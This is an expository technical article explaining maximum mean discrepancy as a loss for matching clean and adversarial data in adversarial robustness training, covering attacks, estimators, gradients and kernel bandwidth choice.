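# Maximum mean discrepancy as an objective for matching adversarial and clean data in robustness training

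## Why compare clean and adversarial data as two distributions?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two samples of data are. It is the distance between their averages after a similarity function called a kernel has mapped every point into a suitable space. Image and text classifiers that handle ordinary inputs well can fail on inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Some defences try to make classifiers harder to fool by adding MMD to the training loss, the number that training reduces, so that the network learns to treat the altered inputs, as a group, like the ordinary ones.

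### Adversarial examples and how attackers make them

A clean example is an unmodified input. An adversarial example is a clean example that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. The classifier labelled the result a gibbon, although people still see a panda (reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

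The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker can change an image. Image papers mostly measure this by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), and a common setting is ε = 8/255. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 values between 0 and 255. The attacker can move each value by up to 8 levels, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. This is a shift of at most about 3% of the full range, but the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once and choose the direction of each.

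That freedom matters more than the size of any one step. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker moves each of $n$ inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $m = 0.1$ and pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the budget above moves the score by about 9.6, while the same step on one pixel moves it by about 0.003. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

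Current systems still have this weakness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA, a language model that receives images through the CLIP encoder. At ε = 8/255, the attack lowered LLaVA's average image-captioning score from 100.3 to 5.1, and a stronger combination of attacks lowered it to 1.1.

### Adversarial training, and why the choice of attack matters

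The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as training proceeds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a clean example, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation within budget that maximizes the loss, and in the outer minimum the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, each training step perturbs a batch of images to attack the network with its current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch.

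If the defender could compute the inner maximum exactly, a small loss would guarantee that no permitted perturbation does much damage. This is usually infeasible for large networks, so defenders approximate the maximum with an attack. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore always means accuracy against a particular attack.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, all in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back inside the budget after each one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. It combines two self-tuning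 versions of PGD with two attacks of other types, one of which needs no gradients, and has no settings for the user to adjust. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) specifies that it must be designed after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence.

The choice of attack matters in both testing and training. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at ε = 8/255 classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. When they trained networks on examples from FGSM, the weaker attack, with a large budget, the networks overfitted to that narrow set and showed no robustness to PGD.

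Even PGD can overestimate how robust a defence is. When a network is nearly certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found one CIFAR-10 model where this happened for almost every pixel value. Dividing the model's class scores by a constant made PGD work again without changing any predictions. They also ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. AutoAttack scores have since become widely used. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard lists them for over 120 models.

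AutoAttack still applies the same procedure to every defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which already came with some adaptive evaluation, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the claimed figure. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A gain against FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence for a defence. A gain against AutoAttack is considerably better evidence, but a defence that no one has attacked adaptively remains largely unproven.

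### From attacked inputs to a second distribution

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer near the output produces a list called the input's features, which the last step of the network uses to compute the predicted class. In a well-trained network, two photographs of cats have similar features even if their pixels have little in common.

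Adversarial attacks leave an image's pixels nearly unchanged but move its features far from those of the original. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which the perturbation grew from layer to layer of the network. Malik and colleagues measured the effect on features with cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The similarity between attacked images and their clean originals averaged 0.53 for the plain CLIP encoder and about 0.95 for their adversarially trained model. Their training loss has no term that compares clean and attacked data as groups, so closer features can be a by-product of robustness. This result doesn't show whether bringing features closer also causes robustness.

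If an attacker runs the same procedure on every image in a collection, the outputs form their own distribution. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that this distribution must differ from the training data as the classifier has learned it, since otherwise the classifier would get the attacked inputs right. This seems hard to dispute for inputs taken together with their correct labels, because a classifier cannot have high accuracy on one distribution and low accuracy on an identical one. The argument does not establish how large the difference is, or whether it remains once the labels are removed.

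Machine learning already had methods for handling two populations that differ. Domain adaptation trains a model on data from one distribution so that it works on another. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a model that learns to tell sea turtles from tortoises in photographs and then has to do so in sketches. A common remedy adds a penalty to the loss that pushes the features of photographs and sketches towards the same distribution, in the hope that a classifier fitted to the photographs will also work on the sketches.

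Song and colleagues built an early defence by applying this idea to robustness, with clean examples in place of the photographs and adversarial examples in place of the sketches. They did so because of the overfitting described above. FGSM always uses the whole perturbation budget, so its outputs lie on the boundary of the permitted region, and training on them covers only a small part of what an attacker could send. Song and colleagues reasoned that if training makes the features of the two populations alike, robustness should extend to attacks that were not used in training.

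The analogy with domain adaptation is imperfect. Target data in domain adaptation usually have no labels, whereas an adversarial image keeps the label of its original, which helps the defender. But the defender has to match a distribution that changes during training, because each change to the weights changes which perturbations succeed. A target set of sketches stays fixed while the model trains.

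### Matching sets or matching pairs

Each adversarial example also has a known clean original, which sketches normally lack. The defender can therefore close the gap in two ways. Distribution matching makes the two sets of examples alike overall, ignoring which example came from which. Pairwise matching makes each adversarial example's features or predictions agree with those of its own original.

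An example with four points shows how much the two can differ. Suppose each image has a single numerical feature, and the classifier labels the image "cat" if the feature is below 5 and "dog" if it is above 5. The table gives the feature of each clean image and of its attacked copy under two hypothetical attacks.

| Image | Clean | Copy under attack A | Copy under attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
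| Cat 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Dog 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Dog 2 | 9 | 2 | 8 |

Attack A makes the model classify every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, so robust accuracy is zero. But the attacked features are 1, 2, 8 and 9, the same set as the clean features. Any measure that compares only the two sets, including MMD, is therefore zero, so minimizing it does not correct these errors. By contrast, a pairwise penalty, the average squared distance between each attacked feature and its clean original, is 49.

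Attack B is harmless because the two cats swap places with each other, as do the two dogs, and the classifier still labels all four correctly. The distribution gap is again zero, this time correctly, but the pairwise penalty still averages 1 even though no prediction changes. Distribution matching is therefore a weaker constraint on the network. That could be an advantage if the stricter pairwise constraint reduces accuracy on clean inputs, though this example can't show that it does.

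Song and colleagues knew of the problem with attack A. They write that even perfect alignment does not guarantee that clean and adversarial examples with the same label end up close together, and they added a separate loss term that uses the labels to pull each class together. Comparing attacked cats only with clean cats would also expose attack A, since the sets would be {8, 9} and {1, 2}.

Liu and colleagues judge that pairwise matching has the stronger record so far. The attack already produces the pairs, so a defender can penalise the distance between the two outputs. They include two well-known defences in this group, TRADES, which compares predicted probabilities, and adversarial logit pairing, which uses the squared distance between outputs. In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang and Wu (2022) compared several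 such penalties under the name "alignment regularization" and favoured the squared distance. Liu and colleagues write that defences that treat robustness as domain adaptation, by contrast, do not seem to have shown their significance. That remark comes from a broad survey and concerns methods that train a second network to tell the two domains apart. MMD needs no second network, so the remark is a reason for caution about MMD but not a result about it.

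### Where to measure the gap, and what to ask of it

The two populations can be compared in raw pixels. Grosse and colleagues did this to detect attacks, by testing whether a batch of inputs came from the same distribution as clean data, and *USAD* (2026) still frames detection that way. Comparing pixels is of little use for training, though, because the attacker makes the adversarial images and adjusting the classifier's weights doesn't change them.

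Features do depend on the weights, so the loss can include a gap measured between features, and training can shrink it. The remaining option is a denoiser, a separate network placed before the classifier to remove the perturbation from an image. Training can move the denoiser's outputs towards the distribution of clean images without changing the classifier. Such components need careful testing because, as Tramèr and colleagues explain, an attacker can often get round a denoising step that blocks the gradient by treating it as if it did nothing, but only when calculating the gradient.

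Wherever a defender applies MMD, it first has to register the difference that an attack makes, and the early evidence on this conflicts. Grosse and colleagues detected a difference with as few as 50 adversarial examples per class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that an MMD test missed attacks on CIFAR even with 10,000 adversarial images, while the title of a later paper, *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), asserts the reverse. If MMD stays near zero under attack, it cannot guide training. Even if it responds, closing the gap does not automatically make the classifier more robust, as attack A shows. Any gain in robustness must also justify the computation and data it requires and any loss of accuracy on clean inputs, where Song and colleagues acknowledged a small drop.

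## How does maximum mean discrepancy measure the gap between two samples?

*A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2006) proposed MMD as a statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution, for instance before merging two sets of laboratory measurements. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton and colleagues, 2012) set out the full theory. Robustness training minimizes the same quantity as a loss.

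### From differences in averages to a distance

Take any function $f$ that turns a data point into a number, and compare its average over the clean distribution $P$ with its average over the adversarial distribution $Q$. If $P$ and $Q$ are equal, the two averages agree whatever $f$ is. With $f(x) = x$ the comparison is simply a difference in means, which misses two distributions that share a mean but differ in spread. Adding $f(x) = x^2$ would catch the spread and miss something else. MMD therefore takes the largest difference that any function in a whole class $\mathcal{F}$ can show:

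$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q} f(y)\Big)$$

The class of functions has to be limited. If it contained every function, one could choose an $f$ that equals 1 on the sampled clean points and 0 everywhere else, and almost any two samples would look completely different, even if they came from the same population. The functions also need a cap on their size, since multiplying $f$ by ten multiplies the difference by ten. But the class can't be too small, or MMD will be zero for some distributions that differ.

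Kernels supply a class that meets both demands. A kernel $k(x,y)$ scores the similarity of two inputs and equals an inner product $\langle\varphi(x),\varphi(y)\rangle$, where $\varphi$ maps each input into a space that belongs to the kernel. (This space is separate from the network's features. In a robustness loss, the network's features are usually the inputs to the kernel.) The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

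$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical points, 0.607 for points one bandwidth σ apart and 0.135 for points 2σ apart.

Each kernel has its own space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. For the Gaussian kernel, these are smooth functions built by adding and subtracting bumps centred on different points. Each function has a norm, which grows as the function gets taller or changes more abruptly. MMD uses the functions whose norm is at most 1, called the unit ball. The values of such a function at two points $x$ and $y$ can't differ by more than the distance between $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(y)$, which is $\sqrt{2-2k(x,y)}$ for a Gaussian kernel. If the points are a tenth of a bandwidth apart, the values differ by at most about 0.1.

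Searching through infinitely many functions sounds impractical, but with this class nobody has to search. The value of a function in the space at a point is itself an inner product, $f(x) = \langle f, \varphi(x)\rangle$. Its average over $P$ is therefore $\langle f, \mu_P\rangle$, where $\mu_P = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\varphi(x)$ is the mean embedding of $P$, the average of its points after the kernel has mapped them. The difference between the two averages becomes $\langle f, \mu_P - \mu_Q\rangle$. An inner product with a vector of length at most 1 is largest when the two vectors point the same way, and it then equals the length of the other vector. So:

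$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|$$

Squaring this and multiplying out the inner products leaves only averages of kernel values, where $x'$ is a second independent draw from $P$ and $y'$ a second draw from $Q$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')}_{\text{among clean points}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')}_{\text{among adversarial points}} - 2\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)}_{\text{across the two groups}}$$

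Each term is an average similarity between points. If the clean and adversarial samples are alike, a clean point resembles adversarial points as much as it resembles other clean points, and the terms cancel.

The derivation also identifies the function that achieves the maximum, which Gretton and colleagues call the witness function. Up to a constant, it is $f^*(t) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,t) - \mathbb{E}\,k(y,t)$, which is positive where clean points are denser and negative where adversarial points are denser. They illustrate it with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance, so comparing only those two statistics would show no difference. The witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more mass, and positive in between.

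### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

The kernel determines whether MMD can be zero for two different distributions. A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions have the same mean embedding, which means MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. Gaussian kernels are characteristic.

With a polynomial kernel of degree two, MMD can't separate distributions that have the same mean and variance. Suppose $P$ puts half its probability on −1 and half on 1, while $Q$ puts half on 0 and a quarter on each of $-\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. With the kernel $(1+xy)^2$, each of the three averages in the formula equals 2, so MMD² is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, MMD² is about 0.036.

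With a characteristic kernel, MMD is positive whenever the clean and adversarial distributions differ. This guarantee applies only to exact values computed from whole distributions, and it doesn't set a lower limit on how small MMD can be when they differ. A real difference can produce a value too small to detect in a batch, so the choice of kernel and bandwidth matters in practice even among characteristic kernels.

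### Three estimators

Training never has access to $P$ and $Q$ themselves, only to a batch of clean points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and adversarial points $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The most direct estimate replaces every expectation with an average over the batch:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_b = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

This is the exact squared distance between the averages of the two mapped samples, so it is never negative. On average, however, it overstates the gap between the populations. *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (2025) traces this bias to the first two sums, which include each point's similarity to itself. For a Gaussian kernel, that similarity is always 1. If two independent samples of 128 points come from the same population, and two random points have an average similarity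 of 0.5, the estimate averages about 0.008 although the true value is zero.

Leaving out the self-similarities gives an unbiased estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

An unbiased estimate of zero has to fall below zero some of the time, so this one can be negative. When the samples have the same size $n$, a slightly simpler version puts the points into pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and averages over all $i \neq j$:

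$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_{p} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} H_{ij}, \qquad H_{ij} = \big[k(x_i,x_j) - k(x_i,y_j)\big] + \big[k(y_i,y_j) - k(y_i,x_j)\big]$$

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* uses this paired form to compare clean images with attacked ones. The form differs from the ordinary unbiased estimator only by omitting the terms $k(x_i,y_i)$. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025) point out in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* that omitting these terms raises the variance very slightly and makes the result depend on the order in which the points are listed.

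A small example shows how much the three can differ. The clean sample is {0, 1}, the adversarial sample is {1, 2}, and the kernel is Gaussian with σ = 1. The kernel value is 1 at distance 0, 0.607 at distance 1 and 0.135 at distance 2.

- **Biased:** the average similarity within each sample is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803. The average across samples is (0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607)/4 = 0.587. The estimate is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587, or about 0.432.
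- **Unbiased:** without self-similarities the average within each sample is 0.607, and the estimate drops to about 0.039.
- **Paired:** with 0 paired to 1 and 1 paired to 2, $H_{12}$ = 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.135 − 1, or about 0.078. $H_{21}$ is the same, so the average is also 0.078.

The two definitions of MMD also agree in this example. The point 1 appears in both samples and cancels out of the witness function, which is $\tfrac12[k(0,t) - k(2,t)]$ before scaling. This function equals 0.432 at 0, zero at 1 and −0.432 at 2. Its average is 0.216 over the clean sample and −0.216 over the adversarial sample, a difference of 0.432. Dividing the function by its norm, 0.658, scales it to fit the unit ball and changes the difference to 0.658, the square root of 0.432.

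### When each adversarial point is a copy of a clean one

In their 2012 paper, Gretton and colleagues derived both unbiased forms for samples drawn independently of each other. When a defender compares a batch of adversarial examples with the clean inputs used to make them, the two samples are not independent, because every $y_i$ is an altered copy of $x_i$. The table applies the three estimators to the clean sample {0, 1} and to four adversarial samples. In each adversarial sample, the first point is paired with 0 and the second with 1.

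| Adversarial sample | Biased | Unbiased | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.432 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 2, 1 (same points, other order) | 0.432 | 0.039 | 0 |
| 0, 1 (no perturbation) | 0 | −0.393 | 0 |
| 1, 0 (no perturbation, order shuffled) | 0 | −0.393 | −0.787 |

If the attack changes nothing, the biased and paired forms are exactly zero. The biased form is zero because the two samples have the same average. The paired form is zero because $y_i = x_i$ makes every $H_{ij}$ equal to $2k(x_i,x_j) - 2k(x_i,x_j)$. The ordinary unbiased form is negative because its first two sums leave out each point's similarity to itself, while its third sum keeps $k(x_i,y_i)$, which is now also a self-similarity. With a Gaussian kernel the result is $-\tfrac{2}{n}(1-\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the average similarity of two different points in the batch. For 128 images and $\bar a = 0.5$, that is about −0.008.

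With real perturbations the ordinary form differs from the paired form by

$$\frac{2}{n}\big(\bar c_{\text{other}} - \bar c_{\text{own}}\big),$$

where $\bar c_{\text{own}}$ is the average similarity between an adversarial point and its own original and $\bar c_{\text{other}}$ its average similarity to the other originals. For independent samples the two averages are nearly equal, and Wei and colleagues prove that the two estimators then differ by an amount that shrinks as $n^{-3/2}$. For attacked copies the averages usually stay apart, so the difference shrinks only as $1/n$. Late in training, when the true gap is small, that can be enough to turn a positive gap into a negative reading.

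The paired form avoids this problem. It compares only points with different indices, so it remains unbiased as long as different images are independent of each other, even though each $y_i$ depends on $x_i$. The copies must stay in the same order as their originals. If a data loader shuffles one half of the batch, the paired form returns −0.787 for an attack that did nothing, as the last row of the table shows.

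Different images are only approximately independent. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* measured statistical dependence among FGSM-attacked CIFAR-10 images from the target network's training set. The dependence score was about 2% higher than for clean images at ε = 8/255 and 13% higher at ε = 20/255. Adversarial training also attacks training images, so some dependence is likely there too, though these figures suggest that it is weak at the usual budget.

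The biased form has a different peculiarity. It includes the terms with $i = j$, and for a Gaussian kernel each of these is $2 - 2k(x_i,y_i)$, the squared distance between an adversarial point and its own original in the kernel's space. The estimate therefore splits exactly into two parts:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_b = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_{p} + \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(y_i)\|^2$$

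The second part, pairwise matching, comes from the distance between copies and their originals. It accounts for 0.393 of the 0.432 in the example with {1, 2}, but its weight is only 1/128 in a batch of 128. If a defence computes the biased estimate on very small batches, some of its effect may come from pairwise matching, and experiments should rule this out before the gain is attributed to distribution matching.

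### How the gradient moves an adversarial point

Training uses the gradient of the estimate, so what matters is how MMD² changes when one adversarial point moves. Only the terms that contain that point contribute. For the biased form and a Gaussian kernel, the gradient of $k(z,y_a)$ with respect to $y_a$ is $k(z,y_a)(z-y_a)/\sigma^2$, a vector from $y_a$ towards $z$. Collecting the terms and reversing the sign, since training moves against the gradient, gives the direction of descent:

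$$-\nabla_{y_a}\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_b = \frac{2}{n\sigma^2}\left[\frac1m\sum_{i} k(x_i,y_a)\,(x_i-y_a) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{j} k(y_j,y_a)\,(y_j-y_a)\right]$$

The first sum pulls the adversarial point towards clean points, and the second pushes it away from other adversarial points. The kernel value weights each pull and push. *MMD Guidance* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same gradient to steer an image generator towards a set of reference images, and describes its two parts as attraction and repulsion. Without repulsion, the adversarial points would all gather where clean points are densest, and their distribution would be far too narrow.

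In the example with clean points {0, 1} and adversarial points {1, 2}, both adversarial points move left, towards the clean sample. The point at 2 has a descent direction of −0.135, because the pull of the clean points (−0.439) is slightly stronger than the push from the adversarial point at 1 (+0.303). The point at 1 moves faster, at −0.607, although it already coincides with a clean point. That clean point exerts no force at distance zero, while the clean point at 0 pulls it left and the adversarial point at 2 pushes it left. The objective matches distributions, so the force on an adversarial point depends on the positions of both samples, not just on whether it overlaps a clean point.

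The force between two points is proportional to the distance between them multiplied by the kernel value. It is greatest at a distance of one bandwidth (σ), about 18 times weaker at 3σ, and more than 30,000 times weaker at 5σ. If an attack moves features far from all the clean ones, the force pulling them back is therefore almost zero unless the bandwidth is large enough.

The estimators differ less in their gradients than in their values. With a Gaussian kernel, each point's similarity to itself is constant, so the main cause of the biased form's excess disappears from the gradient. The ordinary unbiased form strengthens the repulsion between adversarial points by a factor of $n/(n-1)$ relative to the biased form. This increase is under 1% with 128 points, but with two points the repulsion doubles, which is enough to move the point at 2 right instead of left, away from the clean sample.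 The paired form drops the attraction between each adversarial point and its own original, which may be one of the stronger pulls when the original is about one bandwidth away.

In practice the defender changes features by passing the gradient back through the network to its weights, which determine both the clean and the adversarial features. MMD is symmetric, so the clean points get matching pushes in the opposite direction. In the example, the clean points at 0 and 1 move right at 0.135 and 0.607. Unless the defender holds the clean features fixed in this step, the network can close the gap partly by making the features of clean images more like those of attacked ones. It could close the gap completely by giving every input the same features. The classification loss has to prevent that, since a network with identical features for cats and dogs can't tell them apart.

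### When only part of a batch is adversarial

Some training batches mix clean and adversarial examples. Suppose a defender compares a clean sample with a batch in which a share η is adversarial and the rest is clean. The batch then comes from the mixture $R = (1-\eta)P + \eta Q$. Averaging is linear, so the mean embedding of a mixture is the same mixture of mean embeddings, a fact that *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) uses to bound the MMD between more general mixtures. Here it gives an exact rule:

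$$\mu_P - \mu_R = \mu_P - (1-\eta)\mu_P - \eta\mu_Q = \eta\,(\mu_P - \mu_Q)$$

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,R) = \eta\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q), \qquad \mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R) = \eta^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)$$

If only 10% of a batch is adversarial, its MMD from clean data is 10% of the value for a fully adversarial batch, and its MMD² is 1%. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² cannot exceed 2, so a 10% share can't raise it above 0.02, however extreme the attack. Random variation between batches can easily hide a difference that small.

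In *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, Gligić and Farahi (2026) used ordinary MMD to train image generators on handwritten digits mixed with characters from other sources. If a generator matches the mixture perfectly, its squared MMD from the clean digits should grow with the square of the contaminated share. When they raised that share from 60% to 80%, the measured MMD² rose from about 0.025 (calculated from the ratios they report) to 0.046, a factor of about 1.8, which matches the predicted increase of (0.8/0.6)².

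Gligić and Farahi see this muted response as partly a strength, because stray data can't shift the result very far. In a regression where the true slope was 2, clustered outliers pulled the least-squares estimate down to 0.92 on average, while matching with ordinary MMD gave 2.15. For a defender it is a drawback, because the loss is supposed to respond to stray data.

The defender knows which examples are adversarial and can compare them with the clean examples as a separate group. This removes the dilution from mixed batches, but a similar dilution remains if the attack shifts the features of only some images. Suppose the network has become robust enough that an attack shifts the features of only 10% of images and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean embedding then moves by only a tenth of the shift among the affected images, and MMD² is 1% of what those images and their originals would give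 on their own. A penalty on MMD² therefore shrinks much faster than the errors it is meant to remove. To keep the same pressure on the remaining 10%, the defender would have to multiply the penalty's weight by 100, or by 10 if the loss uses MMD without the square.

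## Which kernels can detect the difference between clean and adversarial data?

Every Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so with unlimited data any bandwidth could detect a difference between clean and adversarial images. But a training batch holds perhaps 128 images, and with a poorly chosen kernel, the MMD between the two is either too small to distinguish from chance or has too small a gradient to train on.

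### How the bandwidth changes what MMD measures

Take one clean point and one adversarial point, a distance $d$ apart. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD between them is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 2\left(1 - e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and its slope, the rate at which it grows as the points move apart, is $\frac{2d}{\sigma^2}e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. The table gives both for $d = 1$.

| Bandwidth σ | MMD² | Slope |
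|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.000 | about 0 |
| 1 | 0.787 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

At σ = 0.1, MMD² is at its maximum, but the points are ten bandwidths apart, so the gradient is too small to move them together. The same thing happens in a batch whose points are all many bandwidths apart. Each point is then similar only to itself, and with $n$ points in each set, the biased estimate is $2/n$ wherever the points lie. For 128 clean and 128 adversarial points, that is about 0.016.

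At σ = 10, both numbers are small. That alone would do no harm, since the defender could multiply the loss by 100. The real problem is that the kernel ignores most of what distinguishes two distributions. When all distances are short compared with σ, the kernel is close to $1 - \|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Substituting this into the formula for MMD² leaves

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\|m_P - m_Q\|^2}{\sigma^2},$$

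where $m_P$ and $m_Q$ are the ordinary means of the two distributions. Differences in spread or shape survive only in much smaller terms. The two distributions in the previous section that share a mean and a variance have an MMD² of 0.036 at σ = 1. At σ = 10 it is about two billionths, which no realistic batch could distinguish from zero.

A useful bandwidth σ is therefore close to the distances the kernel has to distinguish. The usual rule of thumb, the median heuristic, sets σ to the median distance between pairs of points in the data. Half the pairs are then closer than σ and half are farther apart, so the kernel values vary instead of all lying near 0 or 1. The pairs can come from both samples or, as in *USAD*, from clean features alone.

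The median heuristic sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of data points, which reflects the overall spread of the data and may have little to do with how the two samples differ. In a batch with ten equally common classes, about nine in ten pairs contain images from different classes, so the median is a distance between classes. If an attack shifts features only a little within each class, a kernel with that bandwidth gives the shift very little weight.

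A defender who doesn't know the right scale can add several Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths. The sum is also a kernel, and its MMD² is the sum of the separate MMD² values, because MMD² consists only of averages of kernel values. With the three bandwidths in the table, at least one kernel provides a gradient at each of the distances 0.1, 1 and 10. The narrowest kernel contributes a slope of about 12 at distance 0.1. At distance 1 the total slope is 1.23, nearly all of it from σ = 1, and at distance 10 the widest kernel contributes 0.12.

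Summing kernels also has drawbacks. A Gaussian kernel's steepest slope in the two-point case is $1.21/\sigma$, so narrow kernels dominate the sum wherever points are close together, unless the defender gives them less weight. The sum also includes the sampling noise of every kernel in it, even those at scales where the two samples don't differ.

### Why the median heuristic fails on pixels

At ε = 8/255, the perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of at most 0.0314 × √3072, or 1.74, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The typical distance between two unrelated images is much larger, roughly 0.25 × √(2 × 3072), or just under 20, because pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25.

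With σ = 20, an image and its attacked copy have a similarity of at least 0.996 and an MMD² of at most 0.0076. Two unrelated images at a distance of 20 have an MMD² of 0.787, about a hundred times as much. The 0.0076 limit also holds for a whole collection of images, because an average of many displacements can't be longer than the longest of them. An attack would reach the limit only if it moved every image in the same direction in the kernel's feature space, but real perturbations differ from image to image and partly cancel out. Even the limit is no larger than the error of the biased estimate, which can overstate the gap between two clean samples of 128 points by about 0.008.

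A narrower bandwidth doesn't solve the problem. At σ = 1.74, an image and its adversarial copy could have an MMD² of 0.787, but unrelated images would be more than 11 bandwidths apart, with a similarity of practically zero. A detector that compares attacked images with other clean images would score every pair as equally dissimilar. During training, the biased estimate would reduce to the part that matches each image with its own copy.

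### The dispute over whether MMD can detect attacks

Much of the evidence on kernels comes from attempts to detect attacks with a two-sample test. The test rejects the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution if the estimated MMD exceeds a threshold. A permutation test sets the threshold by pooling the two samples, splitting the pool at random many times and computing MMD for each split. The two parts of a random split differ only by chance, so if the real split gives a higher MMD than 95% of the random ones, the test rejects at the 5% level.

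The false alarm rate is the share of tests that reject when the two samples come from the same distribution, and it should stay near 5% here. Test power is the probability of rejecting when the distributions differ, which for attacks is the detection rate.

A kernel that can't detect an attack in hundreds of images is a doubtful choice for a training loss, though a failed test isn't conclusive. A detector has to compare attacked images with unrelated clean ones, and the differences between pictures add noise. Training avoids much of this noise because the batch contains the original of every attacked image.

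Grosse and colleagues, whose test succeeded with small samples, used handwritten digits (MNIST), records of Android apps that may be malware (DREBIN) and medical microRNA data. Their attacks included FGSM and a method that changes the few input values that most influence the prediction.

None of these datasets contains natural photographs, and MNIST may be an easy case. The background of a digit image is almost always black, so an attack that lightens it shifts the average image, which even a very wide kernel can detect. The failure reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* was on CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs.

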